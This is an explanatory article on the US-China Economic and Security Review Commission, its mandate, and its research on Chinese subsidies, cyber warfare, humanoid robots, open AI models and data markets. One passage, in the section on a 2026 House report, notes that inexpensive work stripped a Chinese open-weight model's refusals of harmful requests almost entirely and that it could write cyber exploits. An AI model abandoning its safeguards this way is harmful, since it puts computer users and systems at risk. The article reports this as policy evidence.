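# Research by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on Chinese technology and AI

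## The Commission and the kinds of research it publishes

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is an advisory body of the United States Congress. It studies how trade and other economic ties with China affect American national security, and it sends Congress an annual report with recommendations. The Commission also publishes papers by its own staff and studies that it pays outside researchers to write. Many of these publications are about artificial intelligence, the chips it runs on, robots, industrial data or cyber operations.

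### Mandate, members and powers

Congress created the Commission on 30 October 2000, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, and gave it the staff and offices of an older body, the Trade Deficit Review Commission. Around that time, legislators were debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and whether to grant it permanent normal trade relations, which meant ordinary tariffs without a yearly review. Mike Kuiken, now the Commission's vice chair, told the podcast ChinaTalk in *The China Commission's Report* that Congress approved these steps but wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch.

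The Commission's charter requires an annual report by 1 December, in public and classified versions, covering eleven subjects that range from weapons proliferation to the safety of imported food. Artificial intelligence falls under several of these subjects, such as the movement of advanced technology and research to China, Chinese cyber capabilities, and the adequacy of US export control laws, but is not listed separately. The Commission is therefore legally required to assess export controls. The charter also ties its recommendations to "any adverse impact" on US security interests, so looking for harm is part of its mandate.

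The Commission has twelve seats. The Speaker of the House, the House minority leader, and the Senate majority and minority leaders each choose three members. The president pro tempore of the Senate formally appoints the Senate leaders' choices. Each party's leaders therefore fill six seats, no matter which party controls each chamber. Terms last about two years and are renewable. Each member has one vote, and the members choose a chair and vice chair from among themselves.

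Commissioners are not members of Congress. The web page *Commission Members* lists, among others, a professor of global affairs, the head of a firm that surveys the Chinese economy, a former deputy White House chief of staff and a former chief of staff at the Commerce Department. The chair for 2026 is Randall Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defence for the Indo-Pacific, whom the Senate's Republican leader reappointed. Kuiken, the vice chair, worked in the Senate for nearly 23 years and was appointed by its Democratic leader. Kuiken also sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, a US AI company that competes with the Chinese laboratories the Commission studies. In April 2026 the page listed only ten commissioners. The two vacant seats were for the Senate leaders to fill, one for each party.

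The Commission's powers are investigative. It can hold hearings, take testimony under oath and request information directly from the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and other departments, and its members hold security clearances. It cannot make law, write regulations, grant or refuse an export licence, or give orders to an agency. Its recommendations take effect only if Congress legislates or the executive branch acts. In the ChinaTalk interview, Kuiken also described regular informal conversations with executive branch officials, including the under secretary of commerce whose bureau runs export controls.

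### Six kinds of publication

The Commission's main publication is its annual report, which contains its formal recommendations. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* came out on 18 November 2026 and has ten chapters. Chapter 8, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's bid to control each layer of AI, from the silicon wafer to the finished model. Radio Free Asia reported in a Chinese-language news item, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), that the report makes 30 recommendations, ten of them key ones.

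The Commission draws much of its material from public hearings. For the *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, it held six hearings with 50 witnesses from government, business, universities and research institutes. The commissioners adopted the report unanimously, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Because leaders of both parties appoint the commissioners, the unanimous vote is evidence of broad political support for the report, but not evidence that its analysis is right.

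A staff paper is a longer study by the Commission's professional staff, often under a named author. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) is the main technology example of the year. In it, Ngor Luong, a senior policy analyst on the staff, argued that China's downloadable AI models and its factories strengthen each other. The Commission's names for its products vary, and this paper's cover labels it a "Research Working Group Paper".

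An issue brief is shorter, keeps to one question and is mainly for congressional offices. The staff published one on humanoid robots in 2024, and another, *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), on how China is turning data into a financial asset. Neither *Two Loops* nor the data brief makes formal recommendations. Luong lists "areas for additional consideration", and the brief has "considerations for Congress". These can be very close to recommendations. One consideration in the brief is requiring federal agencies to inventory and value their data within six months, which a legislator could turn into a bill with little editing.

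Contracted research is work the Commission pays an outside firm or scholar to do. The Commission's list of publications, *Research*, includes one such study from 22 September 2026 on Chinese threats to the undersea cables that carry communications across the Pacific, with an index for ranking the network's weak points. The Commission credits outside authors. For example, its notice of an August 2026 study on the Dalai Lama's succession named the writer, Michael Schiffer, and Schiffer's firm.

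Commission staff write the *China Bulletin*, a roughly monthly digest of recent events. The issue of 10 November 2026 included an item on proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of the most advanced AI models.

The Commission's newest kind of publication is a reference work, a glossary for Congress and the public. The Commission launched it on 25 June 2026 with the press release *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026) and promised regular updates. The October version of the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) explains about 85 terms under four headings: hardware, AI models and training, data, and ecosystem. Most entries are plain technical definitions, but some also include findings from the staff's other work. The entry on "adversarial distillation", the practice of training one model on the answers of a rival's, repeats a statement from the *China Bulletin* that Chinese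 laboratories are in effect using it to get around US chip controls. The entry on open models describes China as the world leader in them.

### Whose view each publication states

The commissioners are responsible for the annual report and its recommendations. The Commission attaches a disclaimer to staff work, and was still doing so in August 2026. The disclaimer in *The People's Republic of Data*, just before the endnotes, describes the paper as staff research prepared at the Commission's request to support its deliberations. It adds that publication does not necessarily imply endorsement by the Commission, any individual commissioner or the rest of the staff. Contracted studies carry a similar notice. Claims in *Two Loops* should therefore be attributed to Luong, and claims in the cable study to its outside authors.

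The distinction between staff work and the Commission's own positions is easy to miss, and the Commission itself helps to blur it. Its press release for the data brief calls the paper a "staff issue brief" but quotes both the chair and the vice chair promoting it. The staff wrote that Congress should consider whether US accounting standards ought to recognise data as an asset, while Kuiken went further and declared that "Data belongs on the balance sheet." The glossary cites *Two Loops* as a "USCC staff paper" in one entry and a "USCC report" in another. News coverage tends to drop the distinction. Reuters' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* (2026) attributed the argument of Luong's paper to a US congressional advisory body rather than to its staff author.

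The disclaimer still matters. A commissioner can reject a staff conclusion without contradicting any position the Commission has adopted, and the staff can publish without waiting for twelve political appointees to agree. But the Commission asks for these papers, puts them on its website and has its leaders speak publicly in support of them. They are best read as work that the Commission finds useful but has not voted on.

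Some of the Commission's publications are easier to check than others. Readers can trace the figures in staff papers through public endnotes, but outsiders cannot read the classified version of the annual report. First-hand access to Chinese companies is scarce for everyone involved. Commissioners travelled to China in July 2026, and *US party heads to China to examine national security implications* (Wu, 2026) described the trip as the first such fact-finding mission since 2019. Schriver said that the group went to test its analysis against "the ground truth". Kuiken said in the Commission's press release on the trip that they had failed to get many of the meetings they wanted, including some with leading technology companies. The public research on Chinese AI rests largely on documents, published statistics, expert testimony and other people's measurements.

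### From hearing to recommendation

The 2026 work on data shows how a subject moves through the Commission.

On 30 April 2026 the Commission held a hearing, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026). By custom, a Republican and a Democrat chair such hearings together. Leland Miller, appointed by the Republican Speaker, and Chris Slevin, appointed by the House Democratic leader, chaired this one. Seven witnesses testified in two panels, and an eighth expert sent a written statement.

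The issue brief followed 110 days later, on 18 August. In it, the staff wrote about what China does with data at home, whereas the witnesses at the hearing had discussed how China acquires data, much of it from abroad. The staff refer to the hearing in one footnote, and in another they say that the annual report will cover topics outside the brief's scope, such as the theft of foreign data by hacking.

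The Commission released its annual report and its recommendations to Congress on 18 November, less than seven months after the hearing. Chapter 7 of the report, whose title begins "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize", combines the two lines of work.

The Commission did not have to publish the brief, since its charter requires an annual report but does not mention issue briefs. The Commission says it had already raised the difficulty of valuing Chinese data before April, in its 2024 annual report. The dates show the order of events but not how much any one witness or staff paper influenced the commissioners. After 18 November, the matter was no longer under the Commission's control.

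### Export controls, training compute and open-weight models

Three technical terms recur throughout the Commission's work on AI.

Export controls are US rules that forbid supplying certain goods or technology to certain foreign users, or require a licence to do so. The Commerce Department runs the controls that matter most for AI. Some controls depend on the customer. The department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send specified items without a licence, and Luong notes that the Chinese AI developer Z.ai was added in January 2025. Others depend on the product. For advanced chips, officials use a score called total processing performance, which is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 8,000. Officials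 also use performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area.

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train an AI model, the stage in which it learns patterns from data. Running the finished model, called inference, requires additional computing power. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Luong's largest figures for 2025 are 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for a US model, xAI's Grok 4, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The American figure is about 33 times the Chinese one. Chip controls affect training compute because a laboratory with fewer or slower chips needs more time to reach the same total. However, a laboratory that uses its chips more efficiently can get a better model from the same amount of training compute.

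An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters can be downloaded, so that others can run and adapt it. Parameters are the numbers, mostly weights, that are adjusted during training and determine the model's answers. A fully open-source model also comes with its code and training data, which lets outsiders study how it was built. The Commission's staff do not always keep the terms apart. Luong describes a Chinese "open-source approach" in the key findings, but explains two pages later that most of the models the paper calls open are only open-weight. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers reach it through an app or a software connection. Its developer can therefore cut off a user, which is not possible with an open-weight model once someone has a copy. Chip controls do not stop that copy from crossing a border.

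## Studies of cyber capabilities, subsidies and robots, 2007 to 2024

The Commission published research on Chinese technology long before AI models and advanced chips became its main concern. Outside researchers wrote about subsidies in 2007, cyber warfare in 2009 and 2012, and robots in 2016. The Commission's staff published a brief on humanoid robots in 2024, and less than two years later the US government barred imports of new ones.

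### High-technology subsidies

In *China's Industrial Subsidies Study*, the trade lawyer Terence Stewart (2007) examined how the Chinese state supported its high-technology companies, whether that support broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, and what American companies could do about it. The Commission lists the study as contracted research, but according to its front matter, the US Small Business Administration, a federal agency, funded it with a grant, so it is not contracted research in the usual sense.

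Stewart worked mainly from Chinese plans, tax circulars and official statistics, and much of the study catalogues support schemes. One of the best documented is a fund for electronics and information technology set up in 1986. Two ministries publish a list of priority fields each year, companies apply or bid, and the winners receive grants, help with loan interest, or capital. Between 2000 and 2004 the central government paid out about 2.4 billion yuan through the fund, and local governments gave the same projects another 15.6 billion, more than six times as much.

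The evidence on individual companies is more mixed. Stewart examined the subsidies that six large electronics firms reported in their 2005 accounts. At four, the subsidies were less than 0.4 per cent of sales. At the other two, the computer maker Langchao and the chip maker Shanghai Belling, they were about 2 per cent, nearly all of it refunds of value-added tax.

Stewart warned that the accounts left out some support. In March 2007 the display maker BOE announced a grant of 53 million yuan, more than all the subsidies it had reported for 2005, and planned to book it as non-operating revenue. State banks also offered large credit lines, including $10 billion to the telecoms company Huawei in 2004. The subsidy in a credit line is only what the borrower saves compared with a commercial loan, and Stewart did not estimate that.

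Stewart cited a forecast by officials of China's semiconductor association that the government would spend 300 billion yuan on chips between 2006 and 2010. This forecast needs particular caution because the central fund for chip research had paid out 150 million yuan in 2005, and Stewart gave no breakdown connecting the two figures.

The complaint that China disclosed too little still applied for at least the next two years. China filed its first list of subsidies with the WTO in April 2006, more than four years after joining. Stewart (2009), in *Testimony of Terence P. Stewart*, told the Commission in March 2009 that this list was still China's only one and covered only 2001 to 2004.

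Trade complaints did change some policies, though. After the United States brought a WTO case in 2004, China ended a tax rebate that favoured domestically made chips. Stewart recommended more WTO cases, stricter subsidy rules and import duties, but not the import bans or export controls that became prominent in later work for the Commission.

### Cyber warfare

The Commission asked Northrop Grumman, a US defence contractor, to study Chinese cyber capabilities. *Capability of the People's Republic of China to Conduct Cyber Warfare* (Krekel, 2009) covers how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, planned to use computer networks in war, which organisations would do the work, and what they might attack in a conflict with the United States. Krekel's team read Chinese military textbooks and journals, interviewed Western specialists and examined intrusions into American networks,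 but did no research in China.

PLA textbooks treated control of an enemy's information as a precondition for control of the air and sea, and named command systems and logistics networks as the most important targets. Krekel concluded that the PLA would probably combine network attacks with electronic jamming at the start of a war, to slow an American response rather than defeat American forces. A delay in the opening days might be enough for China to achieve its aims in a war over Taiwan.

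Krekel wrote that the Fourth Department of the PLA's General Staff, which already handled electronic warfare, was responsible for the offensive work. Network defence and intelligence gathering probably belonged to the Third Department, the signals intelligence service.

Some of these conclusions rest on weaker evidence than others. The textbooks are authoritative, but the PLA had not published a strategy for network operations, and Krekel found no authoritative public document on when it would use them. The wartime targets are therefore inferences from general doctrine.

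The evidence for state involvement in peacetime spying was also circumstantial. The intruders took defence engineering data and policy papers, which have no obvious value to ordinary criminals, and the effort looked too large for almost any criminal group. Krekel still wrote "if" when discussing whether Chinese operators were responsible. The team found little public evidence of firm ties between the PLA and China's independent hackers.

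The Commission later asked the same firm for an update. Krekel, Adams and Bakos (2012), in *Occupying the Information High Ground*, kept the division of labour between the two departments but revised the account of doctrine. They wrote that the PLA was moving towards "information confrontation", a broader concept that would put all offensive and defensive information warfare under one commander. They judged that Chinese capabilities had become a genuine risk to US military operations, but that many successful intrusions counted as advanced only because the victims had failed to stop or notice them.

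The update also gave more detail on who did the research. At least 50 civilian universities working on information security benefited from about five national grant programmes, and the PLA relied heavily on commercial technology companies. Krekel and colleagues thought these links could allow tampering with telecoms equipment bound for the United States, but said there was no public evidence of it.

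Later Commission papers discuss such ties under the name military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of using commercial technology to strengthen the armed forces. The policy makes threats harder to assess because a civilian product can be useful to the military even if nobody designed it as a weapon.

### Robots before the humanoid boom

In October 2016, Defense Group Inc. completed a study for the Commission, *China's Industrial and Military Robotics Development*. Jonathan Ray, its first-named author, later drew on it when he testified to the Commission about Chinese industrial and service robots, the PLA's robots and unmanned systems, and China's acquisition of foreign robot technology. He also recommended ways for the United States to keep its advantages.

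China's reliance on foreign technology was still a concern years later. By 2024 the Chinese company Midea owned Germany's Kuka, one of the world's leading makers of industrial robots, but China's robotics industry still had gaps. Cheung (2025), in *Sunny Cheung Testimony*, told the Commission that most of China's industrial robots did basic factory work with little AI. Cheung also urged export controls on AI chips, navigation sensors and actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints. Such controls would have little effect unless Chinese manufacturers still needed foreign suppliers.

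### The 2024 brief on humanoid robots

On 10 October 2024 the Commission's staff published the issue brief *Humanoid Robots* (2024), six pages of text followed by endnotes, under the usual disclaimer. They define a humanoid robot by its resemblance to a person and by three abilities:

- **Locomotion** is movement through places built for people, including steps and uneven floors.
- **Dexterity** is fine control, such as picking up a fragile object without crushing it.
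- **Intelligence** is the capacity to perceive the surroundings and act on them independently.

The staff also define embodied AI as the integration of AI software into physical hardware, which lets a machine sense, learn from and interact with its surroundings. The term is broader than "humanoid", since a robot dog with suitable software would also qualify.

The staff's central finding was that no general-purpose, autonomous humanoid robot was yet a viable product for consumers, companies, armies or police, and that it was unclear when one would be. They cited a single news article for this in the endnotes, but they also checked companies' own demonstration videos, including one in which Tesla's Optimus took almost ten seconds to put an egg into an egg cooker.

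The Commission's staff were equally careful about the G1, a $16,000 robot that the Chinese company Unitree advertised as a "mass production" model. It could carry two to three kilograms, and only a more advanced version could be fitted with dexterous hands. The staff could not tell whether the basic price included any AI.

The money was harder to pin down, as the staff acknowledged. Their main figures count different things:

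| What the figure counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for humanoid robot firms, 2023 | $769 million | No separate figure |
| Funding for humanoid robot firms, first half of 2024 | More than $997 million | At least $773 million |
| Private funding for all robotics start-ups, 2023 | No comparable figure | $6.8 billion |
| Government support | $2.2 billion in robotics subsidies in 2019 | Over $6 billion for research on robotics, automation and advanced manufacturing, fiscal years 2018 to 2022 |

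On these numbers, China was slightly ahead in humanoid funding in early 2024. The comparison is fragile because the Chinese figure covers "humanoid robot-related firms", a loose category, and the American one is a minimum. One US company, Figure, raised $675 million in February 2024, which would be most of the American total. Local governments in China were also setting up large funds, including one of $1.4 billion in Shanghai for humanoid robots.

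The brief reports that China accounted for 52 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations. That figure measures where factories install robots, not who makes them, and the staff name Japanese, German and Swiss brands as the leaders of the industrial market. It also doesn't cover humanoids. It does support the staff's narrower point that Chinese industry adopts robots quickly. China had 392 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, compared with 188 in North America.

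A careful footnote in the brief discusses how to translate *piliang shengchan*, a phrase China's industry ministry used in 2023 when it set a goal for 2025. Some news outlets took it to mean that China planned to mass-produce humanoid robots by 2025. The staff preferred the less alarming "batch production" or "production at scale", because in the same document the ministry expected only an early-stage innovation system by 2025 and listed further basic technology goals for 2027. On their reading, the ministry wanted factories to make robots in some volume instead of one-off prototypes. They acknowledged that "mass production" was a plausible translation elsewhere and that two popular translation programs produced it. The footnote includes the Chinese text, so readers can check the translation.

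The evidence on military use is weaker. The staff wrote that Chinese military analysts had discussed replacing front-line soldiers with humanoids, but the source for one scenario, an invasion of Taiwan, was a post on a Chinese blog. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Military-Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* reports that a representative of a state electronics group that supplies the PLA sits on a Chinese robotics committee. This is stronger evidence of military interest, but it does not show that China is close to fielding robot soldiers.

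Chinese manufacturers have gained ground since the staff wrote that they were "rapidly catching up". In July 2026 Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for the uncrewed vehicle industry, told a House subcommittee that Chinese firms' market share was already roughly 90 per cent, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). Robbins, who was arguing for restrictions, also described the market for humanoid and four-legged robots as "still relatively new". His figure does not measure how many of the machines do useful work.

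Locomotion has clearly improved. A humanoid robot won a half-marathon in Beijing in less than the human world record time, according to PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. Running a race requires much less dexterity and judgement than general factory or household work, so this result alone does not overturn the staff's finding about general-purpose robots.

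### From the brief to import bans

Forty days after the brief came out, the Commission released its 2024 annual report. In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) said the commissioners had approved it unanimously, with 32 recommendations. One recommendation asked Congress to consider restricting or banning imports of certain technologies under the control of Chinese entities. These include autonomous humanoid robots "with advanced capabilities of dexterity, locomotion, and intelligence", according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*.

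The brief lists the same three abilities in a different order, which is good evidence that the staff's work informed the recommendation. The commissioners went further than the staff, because the brief's "considerations for Congress" discuss Chinese industrial policy, technical progress and possible military uses but do not propose an import ban.

The link to later legislation is much weaker. A 2025 US Senate bill would prohibit federal agencies from buying humanoid robots from "covered entities". It defines a humanoid robot as a machine that has integrated AI and a humanlike body, can do tasks associated with people, and can understand spoken or written commands. Unlike the brief, the bill requires a robot to understand language and does not list locomotion or dexterity as separate tests. These differences make direct copying unlikely. The bill's sponsors could still have read the Commission's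 work, but establishing influence would take a document in which they cite it.

In June 2026, two Republicans and a Democrat introduced the GUARD Act in the House. According to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026), the act would require federal agencies to review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other designated adversaries, and to bar those that posed unacceptable risks. Any product the agencies had not reviewed within a year would face restrictions automatically. In July, the House passed a bill to stop the military from using Chinese robots, according to Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (2026).

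On 28 July 2026, before Congress had acted, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees communications equipment, announced a ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products over national security* (2026) reported that the ban also covered power inverters, which convert electric current for uses such as solar power. Models with existing approval may stay on sale, according to ABI Research's *From Drones to Robots*.

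The FCC chose products much like those in the Commission's 2024 recommendation, which covered both humanoid robots and energy equipment that involves remote servicing or monitoring. The Commission may have influenced the FCC, or both bodies may have applied the same earlier policy to new products. Washington had already restricted Chinese telecoms equipment and drones, and supporters of the GUARD Act cited drones as the example of what could happen with robots.

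## The 2026 papers on open AI models and industrial data

In 2026 the Commission's staff turned from robots to the AI models and data that might make robots more useful. In the staff paper *Two Loops*, published on 23 March, Ngor Luong argued that China could gain a lasting advantage in AI without matching American computing power. The issue brief *The People's Republic of Data*, published on 18 August, covers China's attempt to build a market for data.

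### The digital loop

The leading American laboratories have mostly pursued scale. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI capital investments in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers, although a footnote gives another estimate of $98 billion for China. Chinese laboratories, which had fewer advanced chips, looked for efficient designs, charged low prices and published the weights of most of their models. Luong leaves open whether they did this by choice or from necessity.

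Publishing the weights starts the digital loop. Outside developers download a model and fine-tune it, training it a little further on examples from their own field. Many then upload the result, called a derivative. Other laboratories can build on the best derivatives instead of paying to train a model from scratch, and better models attract more developers. DeepSeek, for example, transferred the reasoning behaviour of its R1 model into a smaller model made by its rival Alibaba, and claims that the result can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini.

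Luong measured this ecosystem's growth with a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. The cumulative number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American number rose from 213 to 622. China's total grew more than tenfold and the American total less than threefold, but American developers added more models, 409 against 305. China's government claims a much higher count, 1,509. Luong warns that some trackers count every fine-tuned variant as a separate model, which can greatly inflate a country's total.

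Downloads and derivatives are better evidence of a feedback loop than the number of releases. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in August 2025. By the end of that year, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest family on the platform. These uploads show that people adapt Chinese models on a large scale, but not how many of the derivatives anyone uses or how often Alibaba incorporates outsiders' improvements into its next model.

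Price is part of the attraction. In January 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Both scored 47 on a combined index of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so customers could get similar measured performance for a quarter of the price. Luong attributes the low prices partly to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software, and notes that Beijing also subsidises users.

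Luong writes in the paper that, by a venture capitalist's rough estimate, 80 per cent of US start-ups use Chinese base models. This widely repeated figure needs correcting. It comes from an August 2025 article in The Economist, which quoted Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on the entrepreneurs who pitch to it: "I'd say there's an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model." Casado was giving his impression of those companies, not the result of a survey.

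It is also unclear which start-ups Casado meant. The magazine's introduction to the remark suggests he meant all those that pitch, but his words could refer only to those that use open models. On the narrower reading, if a quarter of the start-ups that pitch used open models, 20 per cent of all those pitching would use Chinese ones. Neither reading supports a claim about all US start-ups.

### The physical loop

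In Luong's account, the second loop begins when a manufacturer fine-tunes an open base model on images from its production line and runs it on modest hardware near the machines. The system records new data as it works, such as pictures of faulty parts. Engineers use these data to improve the model, which can then do harder jobs and collect richer data. Competitors cannot get the same data from the internet. China's manufacturing base makes it the world's largest setting for this process, and the country also has extensive 5G networks and subsidies for companies that adopt AI.

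Small, specialised models connect the two loops because open-model developers supply them cheaply and factories use them. Luong relies on a position paper by researchers at the chip company Nvidia, who argued that small models can do most of the routine work in AI agents at between a tenth and a thirtieth of the cost of the largest models. Fine-tuning a small model also takes far less computing than training a large one. Luong therefore concludes that US chip controls, designed to limit the largest training runs, do not address the physical loop and "could be targeting the wrong layer of the competition".

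The reasoning is plausible, but the paper has little direct evidence that the physical loop is working. Its main example is a factory in Guangdong where high-definition cameras on a 5G network feed an AI inspection system. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 per cent and the factory saved more than 1 million yuan, or about $140,000, a year. Luong's source is a web page by Huawei, which sells 5G equipment. Even if the figures are right, they show only that camera data helped an AI system inspect products, not that the model kept improving as it collected more data or that a second factory benefited.

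Two robotics examples have similar limits. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab built a robot-control system on a small Qwen model, which is good evidence that open models help robot developers, but not that data from robots are improving the models. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Fourier have released robot training data openly, so foreign competitors can use them too.

Luong also acknowledges that Chinese developers struggle to get good data. China's data security law limits sharing between large apps and AI developers, and censors keep deleting Chinese web pages. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were still "fragmented and scattered". This is a serious problem for the argument because if factories don't share their data, China has many small loops instead of one large one, and the size of its manufacturing sector matters much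 less.

Broader evidence is starting to appear. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reported a favourable verdict on China's AI in the physical world. But a lead in deployment could come from cheap hardware or subsidies rather than the loop. A proper test would compare the same models at many companies before and after they learned from factory data.

### China's market for data

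Fragmented data are the main problem Beijing's data policy is meant to solve. In 2020 China formally named data a factor of production, one of the basic inputs to an economy, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. According to USCC staff, a framework issued in 2022 laid the groundwork for rules on data rights and exchange, and a National Data Administration opened in 2023 to build a unified market. Chinese policy now recognises rights to hold data, to process and use them, and to manage products made from them, but does not settle who owns the data.

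Data exchanges are the most visible part of the market. Companies list datasets on these government-run platforms, where buyers can compare them. The exchanges also connect both sides with firms that clean the data, value them or check that a sale is legal. The share of transactions made on official exchanges or registered with them rose from under 5 per cent in 2021 to around 20 per cent in 2024.

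Only a small share of China's data trade seems to take place on the data exchanges. The four largest reported about 10 billion yuan of combined trading in 2023, while estimates of China's whole data market exceed 200 billion yuan a year. The staff caution that trading figures are often ambiguous, and some may include deals that companies made elsewhere and only registered on an exchange. Most data still pass directly from one company to another. Listed datasets are often duplicates or of poor quality, and large private technology companies are reluctant to share theirs.

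China also changed its accounting rules. Under US rules, a company that cleans and labels records from its machines would deduct the cost from its profit as it spent the money. Since January 2024, a Chinese company has been able to record qualifying data as an asset instead. The data count as an intangible asset if the company plans to use or license them, and as inventory if it plans to sell them. The company can then try to borrow against that asset. Its initial value is what the data cost to produce, which may be far from what the company can earn from them.

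By December 2025, 136 companies listed on mainland Chinese stock exchanges had recorded 3.8 billion yuan (about $560 million) of data assets. Another 417 unlisted companies had recorded data assets by March 2026, more than 300 of them local state-owned enterprises. According to the USCC brief, such companies had a clear reason to improve their ratio of assets to debts. In June 2026 China stopped approving new data-backed securities, partly because local governments' financing companies were using them to get around borrowing limits. Balance-sheet totals are therefore a poor measure of how much useful industrial data China has.

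The brief adds some evidence for the physical loop. State-funded centres where people train robots have opened in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and Hubei, and the e-commerce company JD has started a data exchange for embodied AI. According to the head of the National Data Administration, China had built more than 500 petabytes of high-quality datasets by September 2025. These are signs of a serious effort to collect and share the right kind of data, but the training centres also suggest that factories do not yet produce enough robot data during normal work.

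On whether factory data are making Chinese models better, the brief says that China "could build on" its manufacturing advantage and refers readers to *Two Loops*, so it does not independently confirm Luong's argument.

The August paper also describes the shortage of other data more firmly than the March paper. In March, Luong cited an Epoch AI forecast that developers might use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. In August, USCC staff wrote that frontier developers had already "largely exhausted" the open web, and one of their three sources was a version of the same forecast. A shortage of public text would make factory data more valuable, so the firmer wording strengthens both papers' case without adding much new evidence.

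USCC staff ask Congress to consider a national data strategy that treats data as an economic asset. They do not define the strategy, though they also raise accounting rules, technical standards and the value of federal data. Their strongest argument is that China, unlike the United States, has made a national decision about data. The case for copying China's methods is much weaker, because many Chinese companies avoid the data exchanges.

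### How far the advantage depends on chips

Luong's boldest claim is that open models and manufacturing could give China an advantage that grows "independently of the frontier model race" and of the controls meant to slow it. But the base models come from laboratories that need advanced chips, so the advantage would not be fully independent of either.

Chinese AI laboratories may be falling further behind. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, and that their developers face pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on a rival's answers). Luong cites an earlier Epoch AI analysis that found an average lag of seven months since 2023.

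If a chip shortage slowed new releases, it would hurt the digital loop directly, since developers would have fewer new models to adapt. It would also affect factories waiting for better base models. But a company that needs software to spot scratched parts may not need the newest base model, and it can keep using one it has already downloaded. Luong's more cautious statement that the collection of industrial data is becoming "increasingly independent" of the best chips is easier to defend than the claim of outright independence.

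Beijing could also slow the digital loop by restricting its own developers. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) judged that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability". If Beijing banned the release of the best models abroad, China would lose outside developers' improvements, but Chinese factories might still be able to use those models.

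### The House report and Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the House committees on homeland security and China published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which gives a more recent picture of Chinese open models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models.

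Some Chinese models are now powerful enough to be dangerous. In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee cite a US developer's finding from September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits, which are programs that break into computers through software flaws. It did so about as well as an American model whose developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Work costing an estimated $4,400 cut the rate at which Zhipu's model refused harmful requests from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

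The committees also obtained evidence from American companies, which is much stronger than Casado's estimate. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models that handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot model, which became public only when an outside developer identified it. The committees chose these three companies as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such use is.

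These examples help explain why measures of use disagree. Luong cites a study by the research organisation RAND that found American chatbots received 93 per cent of visits to the websites of leading US and Chinese models in August 2025. In December 2025 ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek 451 million. Web traffic is good evidence of an American lead in consumer chatbots, but it misses models that companies download and run themselves. Spending figures miss them too. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) noted.

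The committees agree with Luong that Chinese open models are spreading because they are cheap and good, that Beijing promotes them deliberately, and that the United States lacks a strong open alternative. There is no clear sign that the committees took these conclusions from the Commission. The chairmen list their sources as company records, classified briefings, expert consultations, and public and government research. The only publication they name among these is a joint advisory by three federal agencies.

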